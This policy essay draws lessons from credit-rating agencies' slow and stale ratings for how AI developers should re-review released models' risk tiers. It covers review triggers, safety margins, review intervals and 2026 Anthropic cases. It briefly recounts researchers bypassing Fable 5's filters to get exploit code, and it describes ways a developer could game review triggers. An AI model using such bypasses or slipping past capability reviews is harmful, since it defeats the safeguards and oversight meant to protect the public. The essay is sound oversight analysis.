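Rating through the cycle avoids downgrades that the agency would soon have to reverse, but it also delays warnings. *Rating Through-the-Cycle* (Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher, 2013) notes that users of ratings have consistently preferred stability, because frequent changes lead to costly trading. *Effects of rating through cycle on rating stability* (Altman and Rijken, 2004) cites several American surveys in which most investors thought the agencies were too slow. An investor can reasonably hold both views, since a downgrade is costly whether the agency reverses it three months later or issues it after the bond has lost most of its value.

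The agencies argue that investors want stability and that corporate ratings rank default risk well. Both claims are largely true, but they are a weak defence of the Enron and Lehman ratings. Those two bankruptcies were among the largest in American history, but they hardly affect a statistic that counts each of the thousands of defaults in S&P's records equally.

Through-the-cycle rating, which gives less weight to short-term problems, probably did more harm in Lehman's case than in Enron's. Lehman depended on short-term loans that its lenders could refuse to renew. Enron had hidden much of its debt, so a faster method that relied on the same accounts might not have helped much. The agencies also knew that a downgrade below investment grade would force Enron to make large payments.

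The record of corporate ratings doesn't justify the mortgage ratings, which came from different models. S&P also preferred to change mortgage ratings gradually. In July 2007, one of its senior executives wrote that the monitoring group had been able to downgrade a security only after actual losses, and preferably by no more than three notches at a time. This kept the ratings stable for a while, but S&P then had to make many downgrades at once.

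AI policies have an equivalent of the agencies' minimum gap. OpenAI's six-monthly check requires an updated report only if a model's capabilities have "materially changed", so several small gains could build up between updates. No published evidence shows that a developer has delayed moving a model to a higher tier just to keep its tiers stable.

Developers also have less reason than rating agencies to wait before changing a tier. A company's finances may recover after a recession, but a published scaffold normally remains available, and the ability it adds lasts at least until defenders adapt. A good average record would not be very reassuring either, because the tiers could rank nearly every model correctly and still miss the one that enables a catastrophe.

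### Too few people watching old ratings

Moody's and S&P charged issuers for monitoring mortgage securities and had separate departments to do it. According to a 2007 internal Moody's email found by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 26 people monitored CDO ratings. They were responsible for more than 13,000 securities, or about 500 each. The email's writer suggested removing the staff number from a forthcoming publication because critics might use it.

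Ernestine Warner, who led the group at S&P that monitored mortgage securities, wrote in December 2006 that nearly 1,000 deals had data more than a month old. Two months later, she reported a colleague's view that the ratings would not hold through 2007 and warned that her group lacked the staff for its existing work. She later told the subcommittee that resources had been adequate, but two years of emails contradict this. Almost half the monitoring staff also helped rate new securities.

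The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the agencies, found shortcomings in the rating processes of every firm it examined. Its 2008 staff report, quoted in *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*, found that staffing at two agencies had apparently not kept pace with the number of CDO deals. Between 2002 and 2006, the number of deals rose by 700% at Moody's and by more than 900% at S&P.

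Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, testified that the market had grown too quickly for the company to fill its open positions. That may explain part of the shortage, but the agencies could have afforded to rate fewer new deals or pay more for staff. Their operating margins averaged 53% from 2000 to 2007, according to the memorandum in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' exhibits for its hearing on the agencies.

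AI developers may face similar pressure, because the same experts can either test a new model before release or retest an old one. Anthropic said in 2024 that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. But developers do not publish how many people retest released models, so an outsider cannot tell whether they have the same shortage.

They have far fewer items to monitor, and computers can rerun many of the tests. A run of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average in AISI's cybersecurity work, so one attempt at each of Larch's 40 practice networks would cost about $400. Someone would still have to build good scaffolds and check the results. Studies with people, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, are much harder to repeat. A shortage of staff would therefore be a better reason for delay in biology than in cybersecurity.

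### Loans that failed together

A pool of loans protects its safest tranche only if most of the loans do not fail at once. The Senate memorandum cites the Congressional Research Service's finding that the agencies' models wrongly estimated how likely house prices were to fall, how a fall would affect defaults, and how closely defaults were linked. The models also had too little data on newer, riskier kinds of mortgage.

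To see why links between defaults matter so much, suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 10% chance of default. A loan in default repays nothing, and the lower tranches can absorb 20 defaults before the AAA tranche loses money. If the loans default independently, the chance of more than 20 defaults is about 0.08%.

Now suppose that each loan has a 5% chance of default if house prices hold up and a 55% chance if they fall, and that prices have a 10% chance of falling. The average chance of default is still 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. But the AAA tranche now loses money almost every time prices fall, so its chance of a loss is about 10%, more than a hundred times higher than before. A national fall in prices would also damage all the BBB tranches in a CDO that combines them from 100 such pools, even though the CDO may look well diversified.

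The comparison with AI is looser here. A tranche's safety depends on how likely the loans behind it are to default together, so an error about that likelihood makes its rating wrong. An AI tier usually describes one model, and the correct tier does not depend on whether other models improve at the same time. But when many models improve together, for example because a new scaffold suits them all, many tiers can become wrong at once.

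An error in one assessment can also cause errors in later ones. OpenAI judged the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss largely by comparing it with o3, which the company had placed below High. There is no evidence that o3's tier was wrong, but if it had been, the assessment of gpt-oss could have been wrong too. OpenAI also presumes that a model built from one below High needs no extra safeguards, which carries the same risk. A developer that finds an error in one model's assessment should therefore also check any models it compared with that model or built from it.

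### Better models for new securities only

In July 2006, S&P revised its model for subprime mortgage securities and concluded that investment-grade tranches needed 40% more protection against losses. Moody's raised its requirements by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. With a 40% increase, a tranche that had needed lower tranches worth 20% of the pool beneath it would need 28%.

S&P and Moody's used their revised models to rate new securities but did not retest existing ones, even though many contained the same kinds of loans. An old security with a 20% cushion could therefore keep its AAA rating when an identical new one would not have received it. Arturo Cifuentes, an expert on credit ratings, told the subcommittee that this created two classes of securities and left the older ones with inflated ratings.

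Both agencies told the subcommittee that borrowers' actual payments were a better guide than a statistical model. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive similarly maintained that the company acted as soon as loan data warranted it, and that the 2006 loans had at first performed as expected. Weill (2010), who led Moody's monitoring of its mortgage securities in early 2007, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* that the company had believed at that time that the securities had sufficient protection.

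Payment records, though generally useful, were poor evidence for these loans. Many of the loans were less than a year old. Borrowers had also been paying while house prices were rising and refinancing was easy, so their records did little to predict whether they would keep paying once prices fell and their interest rates rose.

Internal emails suggest that S&P had other reasons. In October 2005, one of its managers cited too few staff, missing cash-flow models for some existing deals, and concern about how much a wave of rating changes would disrupt the market. Several S&P managers and analysts confirmed to the subcommittee that staffing and disruption were the real reasons. The agencies also had a reason not to upset the banks that sold the securities, because those banks paid for the ratings.

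S&P had a similar argument over its CDO model. The new version seemed ready in the summer of 2005, but the company took more than a year to introduce it, partly because managers could not agree on what to do about existing CDOs. Under a draft policy from May 2006, S&P would run most of them through the new model and review any whose rating differed by more than three notches. A CDO that failed the new model because its assets had performed badly would still keep its rating if it passed the old one. It is unclear whether S&P carried out this plan.

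Some banks tried to avoid the stricter models. In May 2007, Morgan Stanley thanked a Moody's manager for agreeing to rate a list of planned deals with the old method. A CDO trader also described a theory that in late June 2006 banks had filled deals with bad loans to get them rated before S&P's revision.

The subcommittee concluded that retesting in 2006 could have given investors an earlier warning and possibly slowed risky lending. An earlier warning seems likely, because S&P's own model already required more protection. But retesting would have revealed only part of the problem. Of the subprime securities rated AAA in 2007, after both agencies had revised their models, 91% had fallen below investment grade by 2010, almost the same share as for those rated in 2006. Some deals were not rated with the new models, but the models must still have been far too lenient.

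Larch's developer could make the same mistake. Larch's July review allowed one attempt per network. Suppose the developer then learned that 50 attempts better measured what attackers could do, but used the new test only on its next model. Larch would stay in the lower tier until the following January, when it crossed the threshold in a test with 50 attempts. Retesting Larch in July with 50 attempts would have moved it to the higher tier six months earlier.

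Current policies allow this, since neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's policy requires the company to run improved tests on released models. This evidence is weaker than the Senate's, which came from internal emails and interviews, because a policy can show that a developer has no duty to retest an old model but not that it has failed to.

A developer might also repeat the agencies' argument about actual performance by pointing out that people have used a model for a year without a serious incident. That record would be some evidence that the safeguards work against the methods people have already tried. It would be little help in predicting the effect of a scaffold released last week, just as payments made while house prices were rising were little help in predicting what would happen when prices fell.

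Retesting should be easier in AI than it was for the rating agencies. S&P lacked the cash-flow models it needed for some old deals, but a developer that still offers an AI model has its weights and can run new tests on it. When METR retested 14 existing models in January 2026, it attributed the changes in their time horizons mainly to the new tasks and random variation. A developer would therefore need to rerun the old test alongside the new one to distinguish a change in the model's elicited capability from a change in the test.

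## When should an AI system's tier be reviewed?

A released AI system needs a deadline for its next review and a list of triggers that bring the review forward. Triggers allow a quick response when somebody notices a change, but the deadline is still needed to catch changes that everybody missed. The maximum interval between reviews depends on how close the system is to its capability threshold and how fast its elicited capability is growing. Whoever sets the interval should publish the growth rate they assumed.

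### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger can be a change to the system, new evidence about it, or a change in the world around it.

| Trigger | Examples | Who can observe it | How a developer could game it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the system | Fine-tuning, a new tool, a larger computing budget | The developer, if it makes or hosts the change | Splitting a large change into small ones | Outsiders' scaffolds and fine-tuning |
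| New evidence | A higher test score, an incident, an outside finding | The developer, outside testers, victims of attacks | Testing rarely or with little effort | Abilities that nobody has tested or reported |
| Change in the world | A new public scaffold, a stronger comparable model | Anyone who follows the field | Calling the change irrelevant to its own model | Private tools and methods |

A developer knows when it changes a system itself, such as by shipping new weights, adding a tool or raising a token limit. It knows much less about what customers build around the model, and often nothing about what people do with downloaded weights. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, suggests that developers find out by looking for uses of their models in software repositories, public forums and known malware, and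 by paying people who discover risks.

Suppose a policy requires a review after any update that raises a test score by 20%. Five updates that each raise it by 15% would double the score without triggering a review. To prevent this, the developer should compare each update with the last version that had a full review, rather than with the previous update.

A higher score can't trigger a review if the developer never reruns the test, or reruns it with only the small budget it used before release. Outside testers can help if they have enough access. METR's template gives them the most capable version of the model and versions with the fewest safeguards. It also bars the developer from delaying publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases.

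Incidents are stronger evidence of danger than test scores, but they come after the harm, and investigators may not know which model an attacker used. METR therefore includes near misses and incidents involving similar models.

The evidence behind a tier can also become less reliable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI tests, proposes that test designers record which events would make them reconsider a test. Its examples include saturation, when models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart, and contamination, when the answers have leaked into training data. A developer that finds such a flaw should review every tier that depended on the test.

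New public scaffolds are easy to notice, but each developer may leave the testing to others. A regulator could try a new scaffold on several companies' models and start a tier review for each one that improves. A scaffold built for one company's model sometimes doesn't help another's, because the benefit varies between models and tasks, but a quick test is better evidence of this than a developer's argument. Because new scaffolds appear so often, the regulator also needs a threshold for acting on one, such as a specified gain on a comparable model.

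A stronger model can make an older one riskier even if the older one stays the same. People can use the stronger model to produce training data for the older one, or use the two together. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas and another at working out the details. Together they might enable an attack that neither could support alone, and testing each model separately could miss this.

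### False alarms and missed changes

Suppose 100 systems are in use and 10 of them belong in a higher tier. A trigger catches 80% of these 10 and falsely flags 10% of the other 90:

| | Belongs in a higher tier | Already in the right tier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger starts a review | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| No review | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The trigger starts 17 reviews, of which 8 find a real change. The other 9 are false alarms, because 90 of the 100 systems are already in the correct tier and the trigger wrongly flags one in ten of them. If only 2 of the 100 systems belonged in a higher tier, the same trigger would start about 11 reviews on average, and only about one in seven would find a real change.

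Finding eight dangerous systems probably justifies nine unnecessary reviews. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may deliberately select too many models for further testing, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. It says automated comparisons with earlier models take days, while closer tests of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks. A developer could therefore save time by running automated tests on all 17 systems and closely studying only the doubtful ones. This would fail if the automated tests had the same weakness as the test that originally put a system in the wrong tier.

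The two missed systems are a bigger problem. A second, equally accurate trigger with independent errors would raise the expected number of systems caught from 8 to 9.6, but would also raise the number of reviews from 17 to about 27. If both triggers depended on the same public benchmark, the second would add much less.

The rates of 80% and 10% are invented. To estimate the real ones, a regulator would have to test a random sample of the systems that no trigger had flagged. If it reviewed only flagged systems, it could count the false alarms but not the systems that the trigger missed.

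### Watch lists and temporary safeguards

A rating agency that suspects a rating is wrong can say so before deciding on a new one. S&P Global Ratings' *Use Of CreditWatch And Outlooks* (2009) explains that the agency puts a rating on its watch list, CreditWatch, when it sees at least a one-in-two chance of a change within 90 days. A positive or negative outlook means it sees at least a one-in-three chance of a rating action, generally within two years for investment-grade issuers and one year for others.

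In its December 2025 definitions, S&P still gave three main reasons for placing a rating on CreditWatch. It may need more information to judge the effects of an event such as a merger. It may not yet know how much an issuer's performance has changed. Or it may have changed criteria that affect a whole sector, as it did for subprime mortgage securities in 2006. In AI, the equivalents would be a new tool, an unexplained jump in a score, and a better test.

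Most watch listings lead to a rating change. *The Information Value of Credit Rating Outlooks* (Hamilton, 2006) found that 60.9% of Moody's reviews for a downgrade between 1995 and 2005 ended in a downgrade, and 62.6% of reviews for an upgrade ended in an upgrade. *Does CDS trading impact the information content of the rating review process?* (Kiesel, Kolaric and colleagues, 2018) studied 1,520 reviews by the three largest agencies between 2004 and 2015. It found that 782 of 1,170 reviews for a downgrade (67%) ended in a downgrade, and 312 of 350 reviews for an upgrade (89%) ended in an upgrade. This difference between upgrades and downgrades may not hold generally, since the sample contained only non-financial companies whose default risk investors traded, and Hamilton found almost no difference.

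According to Moody's *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (2006), issuers on a watch list for a possible downgrade defaulted about as often as issuers rated two notches lower with a stable outlook. An investor who relied on the current rating until the review ended would therefore have underestimated the risk.

An "under review" status would let a developer temporarily apply some of a higher tier's safeguards while it investigates whether a system belongs in that tier. The developer might lower the token limit for each task, require identity checks for the functions in question, and monitor more use. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice before full release, in which some developers apply safeguards strong enough for any likely test result and finish the tests during a limited launch.

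Larch, the hypothetical model, would have been a good candidate for "under review" status in July, when it was two networks short of the threshold. Its developer could then have limited repeated attempts while testing what Larch could achieve in 50 attempts.

Developers should not use the status to postpone a decision. S&P's policy is to change a rating immediately if it already has the information it needs. If it is certain that a rating must change but unsure by how much, it moves the rating to its best current estimate and keeps it on CreditWatch. Similarly, once Larch had entered 22 networks, it would already have crossed the threshold, so its developer would have no reason to put it under review before raising its tier.

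A deadline would also help. S&P normally finishes a review within 90 days, but the reviews for a downgrade that Kiesel and colleagues studied took an average of 84 trading days, or about four months. They found that the price of insurance against a company's default changed little in the last quarter of the review, when investors had already learned most of what they would learn. Since AI tests can take only weeks, a regulator could allow 30 days and require the system to move to the higher tier if the developer had not reached a decision, which would give the developer less reason to delay.

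Temporary safeguards have drawbacks. In the example with 100 systems, false alarms would leave users of 9 systems with extra restrictions for up to a month. As with a public register, the developer might have to withhold the method until the safeguards were in place, and could not protect downloaded copies of open-weight models.

### Should moving down need stronger evidence than moving up?

Moving a dangerous system to a lower tier is usually a worse mistake than keeping a safe one in a higher tier. Let *p* be the probability that a system belongs in the higher tier, *H* the cost per month of wrongly putting it in the lower one, and *K* the cost per month of wrongly putting it in the higher one. The higher tier has the lower expected cost when

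*pH* > (1 − *p*)*K*, or *p* > *K* ÷ (*H* + *K*).

If *H* is nine times *K*, the system should be in the higher tier whenever there is more than a 10% chance that it belongs there. The developer would therefore have to be at least 90% sure that the system belonged in the lower tier before moving it down.

One successful attack under realistic conditions shows that a system has an ability, but a failed test may show only that the tester used a poor scaffold. A developer that wants to move a system to a lower tier should therefore have to explain why the earlier result no longer applies, for example because software makers have fixed the flaws the system exploited or because the original test contained an error. The developer should also repeat the test with elicitation at least as strong as before. Since the developer saves money by moving a system down, it should have less freedom to choose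 the evidence.

Reversals are also expensive, which is another reason for caution. Investors pay for unnecessary trades when a rating falls and then recovers. Similarly, an AI customer might have to redesign a product when a model moves up a tier and again when it moves back down.

Moody's tested several ways to avoid reversals. It started with computer-generated ratings that used share prices and debts to estimate default risk for 2,820 companies between 1999 and 2005. These ranked the next year's defaults slightly more accurately than Moody's own ratings (84.6%, compared with just over 80%). But they changed 18 times as often, and only 13.7% of them stayed the same for a year, compared with about 78% of Moody's ratings.

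Moody's then applied rules that changed a computer-generated rating only when its gap from the latest estimate was large, had lasted several months, or had some combination of size and duration. Rules that considered only the size of the gap worked best, because they could match the accuracy of the other rules with fewer rating changes. But a size-only rule had to require a gap of at least five notches to make the computer-generated ratings as stable as Moody's own.

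For AI, this suggests setting different thresholds for moving up and down a tier instead of making every change wait several months. Larch might move up at 20 networks but down only if it entered fewer than 15. A random difference of one or two networks would then not move it back and forth. The gap should never delay a move up, since waiting for strong evidence was part of what made credit downgrades late. Moody's experiment used share prices and treated upgrades and downgrades alike, so it is little help in deciding how large the gap should be for AI.

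A very strict standard for moving a system to a lower tier could backfire, because a developer that expects a higher tier to be permanent has more reason to dispute the result that would put its system there, or to avoid looking for it. The conditions for moving down should therefore be demanding, but public and possible to meet.

### How much safety margin a scheduled review needs

If a developer reviews a system at fixed intervals, the system must start far enough below the threshold to stay there until the developer can act on the next review. The required margin follows from three quantities:

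- *d*, the number of months in which the system's elicited capability doubles
- *T*, the number of months between reviews
- *L*, the number of months from the start of a review until stronger safeguards are in place

Capability grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. A system that crosses the threshold between reviews keeps its old safeguards until *T* + *L* months after the last test. The measured capability must therefore have been below the threshold by a factor of at least

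2^((*T* + *L*)/*d*).

Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time gives *d* = 3.6 months. If acting takes one month, reviewing every three months requires a margin of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2. Reviewing every six months requires a margin of about 3.9, and reviewing every twelve months requires about 12.

That doubling time comes from successive models, and a single released model may improve much more slowly. The table therefore also includes an assumed doubling time of 12 months and the rate implied by AISI's sixfold rise in time horizon if that rise is spread over a year.

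| Doubling time | Margin for 3 months | Margin for 6 months | Margin for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (successive models) | 2.2 | 3.9 | 12 |
| 4.6 months (AISI's result, spread over a year) | 1.8 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 12 months (assumed for a fixed model) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

METR's template includes a threshold that illustrates these margins. A model crosses it if it can solve, half the time, cybersecurity challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. If a developer reviewed the model every six months and assumed the fastest rate, the model's measured time horizon would have to be no more than about 2 hours 5 minutes to stay below the threshold until the next review. At the slowest rate, the limit would be 5 hours 20 minutes. With yearly reviews, the limits would be 39 minutes at the fastest rate and 3 hours 47 minutes at the slowest.

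The formula also gives the longest safe interval for a particular model. If the threshold is *m* times the model's measured capability, then *T* = *d* × log₂(*m*) − *L*. A model at half the threshold could go 2.6 months without review at the fastest rate and 11 months at the slowest, while a model at a quarter of the threshold could go 6.2 or 23 months. A model with a horizon of seven hours has no safe interval at the fastest rate, because it could cross the eight-hour threshold before the developer finished acting. A single interval for all models would therefore be too long for some and shorter than necessary for others.

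*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes a similar margin. Its sample safety case allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for further training with more than 10% of the computation used in the original training. It requires the developer to write a new safety case once the system has used up these allowances. But a year's growth is a factor of 2 at the slowest rate in the table and about 10 at the fastest, so the result would depend largely on the rate chosen. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends leaving room for better elicitation or treating test results as valid for a limited time.

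The margin covers only growth after the test. If a larger token budget would have raised the measured horizon sixfold on the day of the test, the developer would need to multiply the margin by six. Even at the slowest growth rate, a six-month interval would then need a margin of 9 instead of 1.5. Testing with the larger budget would be much more useful than debating the growth rate. The developer would also need to allow for measurement error, which can be large for time horizons.

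Growth may also be uneven, so a new scaffold could use up a year's margin in a day. The calculation works only for quantities that can keep doubling. Larch's score of 9 cannot grow twelvefold because the test has only 40 networks, so its developer would need harder networks or a measure such as the time horizon.

### Balancing the cost of reviews against harm

The safety-margin formula ignores the cost of reviewing. Suppose each review costs *c*, errors arise at a rate of *r* per system per year, and each year in too low a tier causes expected harm of *h*. With *T* now in years, the best interval follows in four steps:

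1. The developer carries out 1/*T* reviews a year, which cost *c*/*T*.
2. An error is equally likely to arise at any point between two reviews, so it lasts for *T*/2 on average before the next one.
3. Errors therefore cause expected harm of *rhT*/2 a year, and the total yearly cost is *c*/*T* + *rhT*/2.
4. The total is lowest when a small change in *T* makes no difference, which happens when *c*/*T*² = *rh*/2.

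This gives *T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*)).

Suppose a review costs $50,000, one system in ten comes to need a higher tier each year, and a year in the wrong tier causes expected harm of $10 million. The review interval with the lowest total cost is √0.1 ≈ 0.32 years, or about 3.8 months. Reviews and errors then each cost about $158,000 a year. Doubling or halving the interval would raise the total by 25%, so a moderately wrong interval is not very costly.

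The formula assumes that errors arise at a constant rate, that no system has more than one error between reviews, that harm builds up evenly over time, and that every review finds every error. A fixed delay before the developer acts adds harm but does not change the best interval, because the delay is the same however often the developer reviews the system.

If each review had only an 80% chance of finding an error, the best interval in the example would fall from 3.8 to 3.1 months. That assumes a later review has the same chance of finding an error that an earlier one missed. If the developer repeats the same weak test, the test may miss the same error every time, and more frequent reviews would add cost without finding it.

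The harm *h* is the hardest quantity to estimate. For a rare catastrophe, it is the damage multiplied by the extra yearly chance of the catastrophe from the wrong tier. A disaster costing $100 billion and an extra chance of 1 in 10,000 give the $10 million in the example. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten in either direction, since the chance depends on attackers' plans and on how well existing safeguards would hold. The best interval is a year if *h* is $1 million and about five weeks if it is $100 million. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of an event with at least 1,000 deaths as unacceptable, but no practical test could measure a probability that small.

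A developer pays for its reviews, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. If the developer counted only 1% of *h*, it would prefer an interval ten times too long, more than three years instead of 3.8 months. This is a strong reason for a regulator to set the maximum interval between reviews, even if the developer knows more about the system.

Different tests need different intervals too. If a laboratory study cost $5 million, 100 times as much as the review in the example, its best interval would be ten times as long, just over three years. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically for AI systems in general and applying the results to representative models. If ten similar systems shared one study, the cost for each would fall to $500,000 and the interval to about a year. Cheap automated tests could run much more often.

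*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to how consistently an AI agent does its work, rather than how dangerous it could become. It found that after about five weeks (plausible range 1 to 21), a measurement became too uncertain to rule out a change as large as the biggest one observed after an update. Even with this measured rate of change, the paper could not determine whether testing every two weeks was right, because the cost of testing and the losses from unreliability were unknown. A developer deciding when to review a risk tier has the same problem and also lacks a good measurement of the rate of change.

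### Triggers or fixed dates?

Published proposals disagree mainly about how much to rely on scheduled reviews and how much on reviews triggered by new evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop on models that estimate how AI capabilities lead to harm. The participants did not agree on how often to update such models, but they generally thought that important new evidence should trigger an update and that a fixed schedule alone was not enough. A fixed schedule can be too slow when conditions change quickly and wasteful when they do not. The triggers listed in the paper include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new test result and the failure of a central assumption.

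Stelling and colleagues argue in their assessment of Google DeepMind's policy that the company should not wait until it notices a jump in capabilities to run tests, because by then the jump may be larger than its safeguards can handle.

The example with 100 systems shows why a combination is better. Suppose the 10 systems come to belong in a higher tier at random times during a year, acting on a review takes one month, and every review is accurate. Triggers start reviews immediately:

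| Rule | Reviews in a year | Total time in too low a tier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly reviews | 100 | 70 system-months |
| Six-monthly reviews | 200 | 40 system-months |
| Triggers | 17 | 8 system-months, plus 2 systems that nobody corrects |
| Triggers and yearly reviews | 117 | 22 system-months |

With yearly reviews alone, the 10 systems wait an average of six months for review and another month for action. Adding triggers cuts the wait to one month for 8 of them, and the yearly review finds the other 2. Yearly reviews with triggers leave systems in the wrong tier for much less time than six-monthly reviews do, and require far fewer reviews.

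This result depends on how many of the systems the triggers catch. If they caught only 3 of the 10, the combination would leave systems in the wrong tier for 52 system-months, which is worse than six-monthly reviews alone. Until a regulator has measured how many changes its triggers miss, it should keep the scheduled reviews fairly frequent.

METR's template combines the two approaches. A developer may have to update its report on a model when elicitation improves or new tools become available, and it must also update reports on its most capable models every six months, with exceptions similar to OpenAI's. One exception covers models whose capabilities have not changed, but a developer cannot know this without testing them. A safer rule would require at least a quick retest before a developer uses the exception.

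Generally worded triggers can cover events that nobody predicted, but they also give a developer more room to decide that a trigger has not been met. METR made the trigger points in its template less specific in August 2025 to match the final version of the EU's Code. A policy could combine a general duty to respond to important changes with a few exact triggers, such as a doubling of a score since the last full review.

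A triggered review should postpone the next scheduled review only if both cover the same risks. If a new hacking scaffold leads the developer to retest Larch's cybersecurity skills in May, the biology review due in July should still take place on schedule.

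## What happens when a released system is moved to a higher tier?

No developer appears to have publicly moved a released model to a higher tier because users had learned to get more out of it. Developers often place a new model in a stricter tier than the last one, but that doesn't change the old model's tier. A few reclassifications may have gone unreported, since developers don't have to announce every change. The closest known cases are all from 2026 and involve Anthropic.

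According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, Anthropic raised its estimate of the overall risk of sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its estimate for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", after finding a gap in its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. The gap had lasted eleven months and meant that the safeguards had been weaker than Anthropic believed, but the models' capabilities had not changed.

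### Why two models disappeared in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong cybersecurity filters and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

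New evidence of capability does not seem to have been the reason. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 past its filters, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Before the release, METR (2026) had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found an improvement roughly in line with the existing trend, although the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its capabilities.

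The government has disclosed much less. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that officials had published neither the order nor their reasons for it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, later told a congressional committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". That evaluation could contain evidence that outsiders have not seen. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer filters to bypass, so officials may have been worried about the underlying model itself. But the underlying model's hacking ability was known at launch and was the reason for releasing it in two forms.

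So, as far as outsiders can tell, the government issued the order because of a weakness in the safeguards. Anthropic announced no change of tier, and its policy has no cybersecurity threshold that the model could have crossed.

The Commerce Department exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic also promised to search its own systems for weaknesses, tell officials about misuse and involve them in later releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

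In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that the administration complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not taken the problem seriously enough when officials called. Anthropic's tests support its view that this bypass was minor, but they don't rule out that someone could have extended it, so a quick fix was still worthwhile.

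Export law was a poor tool for getting a safeguard added. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to remote access to them. The order restricted people by nationality, which is a bad predictor of who intends to break into a network. A power to require a specific safeguard by a certain date would have suited the problem better.

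### How Anthropic came to meet its research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on how fast AI is improving, so the company can cross it without any change to a released model. Under its policy, Anthropic treats the rate of progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before, which means the yearly gain is squared. If better algorithms and more computation normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled rate would give an 81-fold gain.

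In its public risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

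METR published its findings on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might have crossed the threshold by then.

METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the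 Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders also cannot check the estimates properly.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and had warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The stated basis, quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, was "what we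 expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than observations of current models. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, since the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the company's research.

The announcement came five days after METR's review, but Anthropic did not mention METR in the basis it gave, so the timing is only weak evidence that the review prompted it. The company also had another reason to be careful, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. If the threshold had already been crossed by 15 July, as METR thought possible, the announcement came almost four months late.

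A threshold that includes expected progress lets a developer act before the danger arrives, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because the forecast may depend on confidential data about unreleased models.

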